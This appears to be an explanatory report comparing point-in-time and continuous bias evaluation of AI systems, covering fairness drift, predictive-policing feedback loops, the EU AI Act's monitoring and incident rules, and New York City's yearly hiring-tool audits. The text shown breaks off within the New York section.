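# Continuous versus point-in-time evaluation of AI systems for bias and harm

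## What the two kinds of evaluation are, and why measured bias changes

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, estimate house prices, check welfare claims and write text. These systems may serve some groups worse than others, and an evaluation is an attempt to measure whether they do. A point-in-time evaluation tests the system at one moment, and people then rely on the result, sometimes for years. Continuous evaluation repeats the measurement throughout design, use and updating, with set rules for when someone has to act. A third kind, event-triggered evaluation, tests the system again because something has changed, such as the model or the people it assesses.

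At least two organisations are usually involved: a provider, which develops and supplies the system, and a deployer, which uses it on people. For example, a software company that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it is a deployer. The provider knows how the model works but may never learn who applied to the supermarket, while the deployer has the applications but often cannot look inside the model.

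### The checks on a timeline

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into stages, from data collection through training to deployment and the period after it, and argues that bias can enter at any stage. Evaluators can also check for bias at any stage.

| When | What someone examines | Who usually does it | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data: who is in it, who is missing, who labelled it | Provider | Point-in-time |
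| Before release | The finished model, on test cases | Provider or outside assessor | Point-in-time |
| At each output | One answer or image, with an output filter that can block or alter it | Provider or deployer | Point-in-time, once per output |
| At fixed intervals | Decisions from a past period, such as a year | Deployer or outside auditor | Point-in-time |
| After a change | The new version, or the new group of users | Provider or deployer | Event-triggered |
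| Throughout use | The same rates, computed again and again | Deployer, often with the provider's help | Continuous |

Although an output filter runs continuously, it handles one output at a time, so it can't measure differences between groups. Finding out whether a company rejects women more often than men, for example, requires counting many decisions.

Checks before release can stop a bad system before it reaches anyone. They also produce a dated result that a buyer or regulator can hold someone to. Their weakness is that they assume conditions will stay the same after release. According to *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), early methods of AI assessment required that the model not change and that the data it processed in use resemble its training data.

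### Putting a number on bias

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, measured by a stated metric. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias is not an objective property of a system and has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference, so two competent testers using different metrics can disagree about the same model.

The simplest metric starts from the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome:

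selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

The impact ratio compares groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

In San José State University's teaching example, *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so the men's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67.

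A ratio of 0.67 falls below the usual benchmark, the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that US federal agencies issued in 1978. According to the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies "generally" regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. Such a ratio is a warning sign, not a legal finding, and an employer can still defend the procedure with evidence that it predicts job performance. A smaller gap may also count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period, which leaves some room for repeated measurement.

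The rule's standing in American law is now in doubt, though its arithmetic does not depend on the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination. By October a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) expects employers' liability for such disparities to outlast the guidelines.

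A model can select two groups at the same rate and still make more mistakes with one of them. Suppose two groups each send 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and a model accepts 40 from each. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if 36 of the 40 accepted in the first group are qualified and only 26 of the 40 in the second, the model has rejected 28% of the qualified people in the first group (14 of 50) and 48% in the second (24 of 50). It has also accepted 8% of the unqualified people in the first group and 28% in the second. A metric called equalized odds requires both of these error rates to match across groups. Overall accuracy does not show such a gap. If a system is right 95% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 50% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%.

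Error rates are harder to get than selection rates, which are available the day the decisions are made. Calculating error rates requires finding out who was qualified, which may take months and is sometimes impossible. An employer, for example, never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

Some harms affect all groups equally. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to everyone at the same rate has an impact ratio of 1.00. Testers track this kind of harm with an absolute measure, which may be wrong or harmful outputs per thousand, accuracy against a known answer, or money lost. They compare the result with a fixed limit or with the system's own past results. Brecker and colleagues give two cases. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products, and the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020. The property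 company Zillow lost $304 million on a system that overvalued the houses it was buying, and closed the system in November 2021.

### How a result goes out of date

Both of those systems had worked. A test result can become outdated in five ways: the people being assessed change, the world changes, someone updates the model, staff use it differently, or the system's own decisions shape the data it later learns from.

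The impact ratio can change when the mix of applicants changes, even if the model stays the same. For example, a hiring model might accept 60% of applicants with long employment records and 20% of those with short ones, using no other information about them. At the time of the test, half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, have long records, so the model accepts 40% of each group and the impact ratio is 1.0. A year later, three quarters of group B have short records, perhaps because the employer began advertising to school leavers in a different part of town. If group A's mix is unchanged, the model still accepts 40% of group A but only 30% of group B, and the impact ratio falls to 0.75.

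| | Long records | Short records | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both years | 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40% |
| Group B, at the test | 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40% |
| Group B, a year later | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% |

The impact ratio has fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). It dropped below the 0.80 threshold when group B's share of short records passed 70%. This is a small example of fairness drift, a change in measured bias after a system goes into use.

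The model may not have become unfair, though. It still treats the two groups identically among people with the same length of record, and a metric that compared only those people would have stayed at 1.00 all year. The impact ratio flags the result, and the question is then whether length of record predicts good work. If it does, the employer has a defence; if not, the model could always have caused this harm, and the first test missed it because it happened to be run when the effect cancelled out.

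Sample size also affects the measured gap. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more in roughly 15% of samples, even if the underlying rates were equal. With 1,000 in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A small employer that recomputes its ratio every week will therefore mostly see noise, unless it uses statistical tests designed for repeated checks.

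A system can also assess someone its testing never covered. A data scientist told Brecker and colleagues about a health system that detected certain illnesses from the way users walked. It did well in testing but later had trouble with a person whose rare illness changed their gait in a way absent from the training data. The developers at first blamed the hardware.

When the world changes, the same inputs no longer predict the same outcomes. Instacart's accuracy fell because customers changed their shopping habits during Covid-19, and Zillow's model had not kept up with the housing market. Neither case concerned bias between groups, but bias can change in the same way. If long records stopped predicting good work in one group's usual trades, the hiring model would still accept the same people, so its selection rates would not change. Only its error rates, which take longer to measure, would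 get worse.

Updates are the easiest change to notice because someone makes them on purpose, but their effects are harder to foresee. The experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed in 2022, including engineers, auditors and researchers, said that most systems do not learn by themselves in operation; people retrain them by hand on new data. An assessor usually cannot tell beforehand which of the new data will alter the model's behaviour, and one data scientist described the risk as "becoming biased along the journey". Many organisations respond by not retraining at all. This is a reasonable way to keep a point-in-time test relevant, because the tested model stays in use, but the system is still exposed to changes outside the model. Interviewees also said that the cost of tools for continuous reassessment would make some uses of AI unprofitable, and that the tools detected deviations only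 after they had occurred. Prices and products may well have changed since 2022, but late detection is harder to avoid because live decisions can be measured only after they are made.

Staff can change the outcome without changing the software. A recruiter who used to interview everyone above a pass mark may start interviewing only the top ten. The scores are the same, but groups that pass at equal rates may be very unequally represented among the highest scorers. Under the EEOC guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people with it. The provider could not tell from the model's code or version number that the practice had changed.

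### When decisions shape the data: predictive policing

The remaining cause is the feedback loop, which researchers have studied most closely in predictive policing. Software forecasts crime from past police records, and police send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. Because officers record crime where they are, more patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime there, which raises the next forecast and brings more patrols.

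Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this for Oakland, California, in a 2016 study that Lum summarised in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, HRDAG, 2016). They gave the city's recorded drug crimes to the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, and compared its suggestions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on health surveys and census data. Estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. The Markup (2021) later pointed out that the study did not involve actual predictions made for a police force. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on the Oakland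 estimates being right, because even if the crime data were representative at the start, using the algorithm would make them unrepresentative.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of this. In their model one officer visits district A or district B each day, and the chance of visiting A equals A's share of the incidents on record. Imagine an urn with a red ball for every incident recorded in A and a black ball for every one in B. Draw a ball, send the officer to that district, put the ball back, and if the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the expected share of new balls that are red is

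n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where an unbiased record would give λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B). Past records tilt the new ones, and the tilt compounds. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols end up in the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is a random draw that depends on the starting records, and the system never learns that the districts are alike.

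In a simulation using Oakland figures for the two districts with the most incidents, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the busier district, but the simulated allocation converged on 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Discarding some of the incidents that officers discovered did correct it in the model. For example, if police spend 90% of their days in a district, the method discards 90% of the incidents they find there. This correction assumes that both police discoveries and residents' reports reflect real crime, which the researchers admit is doubtful.

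A newer study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), simulated 300 days of policing using crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to wherever recent crime is densest. The study modelled hot spots policing with one month of crime history and with a year of it. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance. Eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports counted.

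On average, PredPol was the fairer system. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight scenarios when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But its bias grew faster on most measures, and inequality between individual neighbourhoods rose over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for hot spots policing using a month of data and three using a year of data. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assault records, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crime records.

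These results show that the date of a test can change its outcome. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in half the scenarios on the first day, but by the last day hot spots policing with a year of data led in six of eight. The racial gap shrank in some runs, and Semsar and colleagues found that in every such case patrols had begun by favouring neighbourhoods of one race and were shifting towards the other. An auditor who measured such a system when patrols were about evenly balanced would find almost no bias, even though the system was moving towards a bias in the opposite direction.

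The simulation also has large gaps. It treats recorded crime as all crime, assumes that residents of every neighbourhood report at the same rate, and ignores any effect of patrols on crime itself. There is less evidence from actual policing. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. The trial did not track where police ended up after long use of the algorithm, which is where a feedback loop would show.

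A rule about testing for bias can be judged by which of these five changes its checks can detect, how soon they can detect them, and who must act on the result. In the hiring example, the deployer has the applications that reveal the fall to 0.75, but only the provider may be able to change how much a short record counts. The deployer can stop using the tool, but it has to compute the ratio first to find the problem.

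## Checks before market entry: the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, providers of some AI systems must show that their product meets a list of requirements before selling it, much as makers of lifts and medical devices must. The strictest requirements apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include tools that filter job applications or rank candidates, as well as many systems used in education, policing and critical infrastructure.

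Providers of hiring tools do not have to meet these requirements yet. The EU postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other systems that the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

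The delay covers the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. The articles on conformity assessment, post-market monitoring and incident reporting are in other parts, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed, so these articles have little practical effect before December 2027.

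### A hiring tool's path through the Act

Take again the software company that provides a tool for sorting job applications and the supermarket chain that deploys it.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identifying, testing for and reducing foreseeable risks | Provider | From design onwards, with regular updates |
| Data checks (Article 10) | Examining training and test data for bias | Provider | Before release |
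| Feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | Designing a system that keeps learning so that it does not reinforce its own bias | Provider | Before release |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Checking the system against the high-risk requirements | Provider | Before release and after a substantial modification |
| Monitoring by the user (Article 26) | Watching how the system operates, following the provider's instructions | Deployer | Throughout use |
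| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collecting and analysing data on performance | Provider | For the system's lifetime |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Reporting to a national authority | Provider, which the deployer must alert | Usually within 15 days of becoming aware |

Under Article 9, the software company must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The company chooses these to suit the tool's purpose, and might require, for example, an impact ratio of at least 0.80 or equal error rates. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, call this kind of rule an evaluation obligation because it requires a process for identifying risks but does not prescribe a result.

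Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will be used on. The company must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data it examines may come from other employers. The hiring model described earlier, which favoured applicants with long employment records, would have passed a test on a sample in which both groups had the same mix of records.

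Testing for bias also requires knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law allows employers to process applicants' sex and age under its ordinary rules, but it puts ethnicity, religion, health and some other characteristics in special categories that are much harder to use lawfully. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a of the amended Act extends the exception to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The supermarket can now use applicants' ethnicity to look for bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict access to the information, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

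These conditions suit a single investigation better than repeated measurement. A supermarket that deletes its ethnicity data after fixing a problem will need to collect new data to check whether the problem has come back. It is also not allowed to give other parties access to the data, so it cannot send the software company a file of applicants with their ethnicity attached. It could presumably send selection rates for each group, since these do not identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

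Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that keep learning after release must design them to minimise the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Hiring tools can create a loop similar to the one in predictive policing. A tool that learns from the careers of people the supermarket hired gets no information about the people it rejected, so it cannot correct its mistakes about them. But the rule may miss the most common form of this loop. Recital 128 of the Act describes systems that continue to learn as adapting automatically, while the experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed said that people usually retrain systems by hand. A company that retrained its tool every year on the supermarket's own hires would create the same loop, and would have to catch it through the data checks in Article 10.

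The company then carries out the conformity assessment. For most systems that the Act lists by use, including hiring tools, *Article 43* provides for "internal control", in which the provider checks its own documentation and procedures without an outside assessor. Some biometric systems need approval from an independent body, whose certificates last no more than four years. Self-assessment of a hiring tool produces no certificate, so it has no expiry date. The European Commission can later require outside assessment for hiring tools, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

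### When a change requires a new assessment

The company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change to the system after release that the company did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

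The definition requires a change to the system, so a change in who applies does not meet it. In the earlier hiring example, the Act would not have required a new conformity assessment, however far the impact ratio fell.

Changes to the model are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and have to carry out a new assessment itself.

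CERRE also describes several smaller changes whose status is unclear:

- The retailer uses the same tool for all its vacancies.
- HR retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes how it performs for different demographic groups.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes its accuracy.

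A provider can describe future changes in the system's documentation, and for systems that keep learning, changes it has determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications. US regulators approve similar plans for updates to medical devices, but no regulator approves the plan for a hiring tool beforehand. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A broad description of planned retraining could spare a company many later assessments, although the changes must still stay within the limits set in its risk assessment.

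Small updates can also add up. If a tool starts with an impact ratio of 0.95 and loses 0.02 at each quarterly retraining, it will be at 0.79 after two years, although no single update looks important. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It would otherwise leave routine updates outside the rules, because providers might stop improving their systems if every update risked a new assessment. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, and they would benefit from a lenient reading. The concern is still reasonable, because many organisations already avoid retraining to keep an earlier assessment valid. Reassessment may also be less work than it sounds, because EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, does not require companies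 to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

Some tools have no first assessment to compare with. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose AI assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but some ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this makes the assistant a high-risk system. If it does not, nobody has to test it for bias in hiring before or after HR starts using it.

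The Act also exempts many older systems. Under the amended Article 111, it applies to a high-risk system released before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. The official text refers to "significant changes in their designs" without defining the phrase, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases as "substantially modified". The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new employers for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

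For private employers, this exemption favours the systems most exposed to outside change. In 2032, an employer could be using a model whose design has not changed since 2027 to make decisions about a very different group of applicants, and the Act's monitoring duties would not apply to that model.

### Monitoring after release

A hiring tool's conformity assessment can stay valid indefinitely, so critics who describe the Act's approach as a snapshot are right about that part of it. But the Act also requires risk management throughout a system's life, and the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still meets the high-risk requirements, including those on bias.

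Continuous evaluation needs set rules for when someone has to act, and Article 72 contains none. It specifies no bias metric, no interval between measurements and no threshold at which the provider must investigate. A company could decide that a yearly customer survey is enough, or it could compute impact ratios every month and suspend the tool whenever one fell below 0.80. An authority might reject the survey as inadequate, because the article requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risks, but it would have no fixed standard to cite.

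The Commission was originally due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendments replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Lawmakers wanted to give providers more flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisations. A binding template could have required every plan to state a metric, an interval and a threshold, which a voluntary one can only recommend. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for continuous auditing, but the Act does not require providers to use it.

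The provider also depends on data that the supermarket holds. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", but the Act does not require the supermarket to send records of its decisions broken down by group. Under Article 26, the supermarket must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider "where relevant". The provider could fill the gap by contract, for example by requiring customers to report monthly selection rates for men and women. A large employer might refuse, and a small one might have too few applicants for the rates to be informative.

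The Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. An employer that deletes them after six months cannot use them to compare this spring's applicants with last spring's, and a slow change may be visible only over a year or more. Comparing spring with autumn instead could be misleading, because hiring is seasonal in many businesses.

The software company usually makes the updates itself, but it will learn that recruiters are using the scores differently only if the supermarket tells it or the instructions require the supermarket to check.

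Updating one AI system can also make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates patients' surgical risk and others use its score to adjust anaesthetic doses and to decide when to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating. A planned update makes the risk score more accurate for elderly patients, but the warning system may then perform worse because its provider tested it with the old scores. The warning system's own update history would not show the cause, since nobody has changed that system. Article 72 requires monitoring to cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the warning system's provider must first learn of the other company's update.

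### Whether a gradual rise in bias is a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Those laws include the ban on discrimination in employment, so a biased hiring tool can cause a serious incident even if nobody is physically harmed.

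Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it objectively, so a falling impact ratio would not by itself show unlawful discrimination. A practice with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if length of record predicts good work and the supermarket has no less harmful way to choose. EU law has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule to indicate when a ratio is low enough to investigate.

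It is also uncertain whether a slow change counts as an "incident or malfunctioning", because the model may be working exactly as its designers intended. The words "directly or indirectly" support a broad reading, as does the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which describes reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". But a report becomes due only after the harm amounts to a breach of the law, which is late for an early warning. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about how serious an incident has to be. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but was still seeking comments on a draft in September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

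On the most natural reading, a gradual rise in bias becomes reportable when it results in unlawful discrimination that the AI system is at least reasonably likely to have caused. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must then report immediately, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement, which means certain breaches that affect people in several member states. The provider must also investigate, take corrective action, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must act within seven days and inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

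These deadlines work well for events that happen on a specific date. With gradual bias, the deadline runs from when someone becomes aware of a breach, which won't happen unless someone compares the groups. Even an employer that computes a ratio of 0.75 could argue that it knows only about a disparity, since lawyers may take months to decide whether the disparity is unlawful. An employer that never calculates the ratio can more easily claim that it was unaware of a breach.

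Other duties apply before a breach is proven. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must correct or withdraw it. These duties are better suited to slow changes than incident reporting is, but they still depend on someone having measured the bias.

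### What the authorities can inspect

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. They can demand full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also obtain source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. An inspector could use the development data to repeat the software company's original bias test, but would also need the supermarket's recent applications to find out whether the tool is biased now.

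The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise some hiring tools. The amendments give it exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or group developed both. If a maker of large language models builds a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office will supervise it, whereas a national authority will supervise a similar tool that an independent company builds on a licensed model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms, as defined in the Digital Services Act.

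The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A supermarket that buys a tool from a large AI company would therefore answer to its national authority, and the seller would answer to the AI Office. Investigators looking into a change in bias would often need evidence from both companies, so the two authorities would have to cooperate. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

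During an inspection, AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works and preserve relevant data, and it can bring in outside experts and auditors. A company that refuses to comply may face fines, plus periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

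Bodies that enforce equality law can also request documents created under the Act. Under the amendments, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if it does not have them. This could help an equality body that has received complaints from rejected applicants but does not know which software the employer used. However, the equality body must wait for the authority to respond, unless other laws allow it to ask the company directly.

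It is unclear whether authorities will have enough staff to use these powers. The Act requires each country to employ a sufficient number of permanent staff with expertise in AI, data and fundamental rights, but sets no minimum. Each country must also report on its resources every two years. The amendments promise the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, and allow it to recover its costs from companies that break the rules. It will have to pay for routine checks on compliant companies from its own budget. Lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk duties because national authorities were not ready, which suggests that capacity was already a problem before those duties took effect.

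### The case for checks before release

Gillis and colleagues make the strongest argument for examining a system before anyone uses it. Human decision-makers can rarely say in advance exactly how they will treat every case, but a trained model can be run on test cases, so a regulator can find a harmful rule before it harms anyone.

Their other reason is fairness to the firm, since outcomes depend partly on events it does not control. Suppose a bank lends sensibly on the evidence available, and a recession then causes many borrowers to default. Punishing the bank for the defaults would be punishing it for bad luck. The regulator can instead judge the bank's conduct by examining the lending model and the data the bank had when it built the model.

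Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage a rule governs from the stage when someone checks compliance. A rule can govern what happens before training, the trained model before release, or the results after release. The check can come at the same stage or later. For example, a ban on using race as an input governs the period before training, but a regulator might not check whether a bank obeyed it until after finding racial disparities in the bank's loans. American disparate impact law works similarly. When outcomes differ between groups, a court asks whether the employer had a good business reason for its selection method.

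They illustrate the value of this separation with a numerical example. A lender chooses between a risky policy, which lends to many people, and a conservative one. (A third policy, which nobody prefers, doesn't affect the results.) The economy will be either good or bad. The lender earns 6 from the risky policy in a good economy and 2 in a bad one, compared with 4 and 1 from the conservative policy. The regulator, which also cares about borrowers who can't repay, values the risky policy at 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, and the conservative policy at 2 in either.

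Before choosing a policy, the lender sees data about the future economy. Three quarters of the time the data are promising, and the economy then has a two-thirds chance of being good. The rest of the time the data show that the economy is certain to be bad. The regulator wants the lender to choose the risky policy when the data are promising and the conservative policy otherwise. Without regulation, the lender always chooses the risky policy. The table shows what happens under different rules, where *c* is the cost of inspecting the lender's model and data.

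| Rule | Lender's choice | Average value to regulator | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty (−6) after a bad outcome | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before every release | Risky only when the data are promising | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Risky only when the data are promising | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

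The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious. With promising data, the risky policy now earns the lender 2 on average (⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × −6), while the conservative policy earns 3 (⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1). Inspecting the model avoids this, because the lender knows it will not be penalized for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

The regulator can get the best result most cheaply by waiting for a bad outcome and then inspecting what the lender did before release. Promising data is followed by a bad economy a quarter of the time (¾ × ⅓), so the regulator pays for only a quarter as many inspections. This part of the argument also supports monitoring after release, since the regulator has to see the bad outcome to know when to inspect. Loan defaults are easy to see, but in hiring someone has to collect the data and compare the groups.

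The result also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty reduced the lender's profit to 0 instead of −6, the lender would choose the risky policy only when the data were promising, and the regulator would get its preferred result without inspecting any models. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this but note that such a penalty might fail under slightly different assumptions. They also accept that judging outcomes alone can be enough when penalties are effective and a system's real-world data closely resemble its training data.

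Checks before release are less attractive when inspection is expensive or the model is too complex to understand. Regulators often rely on a simplified description of a model, such as a list of its most important inputs. If the risky and conservative policies look alike in that description, inspection won't show the regulator which one the lender has chosen. The description has to capture the difference the regulator cares about.

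The AI Act provides only part of what Gillis and colleagues recommend. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system before release, and the authorities usually become involved afterwards. Self-assessment can still prevent harm if the company is honest and competent, and it produces documents that an authority can examine later. However, a biased tool can still reach its first applicants without an independent examination.

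The argument about luck also weakens over time. In the lending example, the lender chooses a policy once and the economy turns out well or badly once. A real employer may use the same hiring tool for years. If the applicants change in the first month and the impact ratio falls, the employer has been unlucky. But if the ratio is still 0.75 a year later, and the employer could have measured it at any time, the employer has chosen to keep using the tool. Judging that choice requires evidence from after the release. Gillis and colleagues also treat the developer and the user of a system as a single firm, so they avoid the problem of the provider and the deployer each holding half the evidence. They leave open how often a regulator should audit.

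## Yearly audits of hiring tools: New York City's Local Law 144

Employers in New York City may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city enacted this requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

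The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider of a hiring tool, while the New York law puts them on the deployer, which has the job applications. The New York law also normally requires the auditor to use real hiring decisions. A yearly audit can therefore detect changes that a check before release would miss, if they show up in the year's figures.

### What an employer has to do

If the supermarket chain from the earlier examples opened stores in New York, it would first have to decide whether the law covers its tool for sorting applications. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. The law applies only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight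 than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. If the supermarket's recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight, the law does not apply. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, as Wright and colleagues point out, and there is no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is outside the rules.

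If the law covers the tool, the supermarket needs an independent auditor. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the supermarket or the software company, or have a significant financial interest in either.

The auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of how the tool assessed real candidates, and these may come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of other companies' data if it has never used the tool or has added its own records to the pool. The auditor may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules set no limit on the age of the data, and in one of the city's examples an employer uses three years of records.

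For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. The auditor must make these comparisons by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women and Hispanic men. The auditor may exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios if they explain why.

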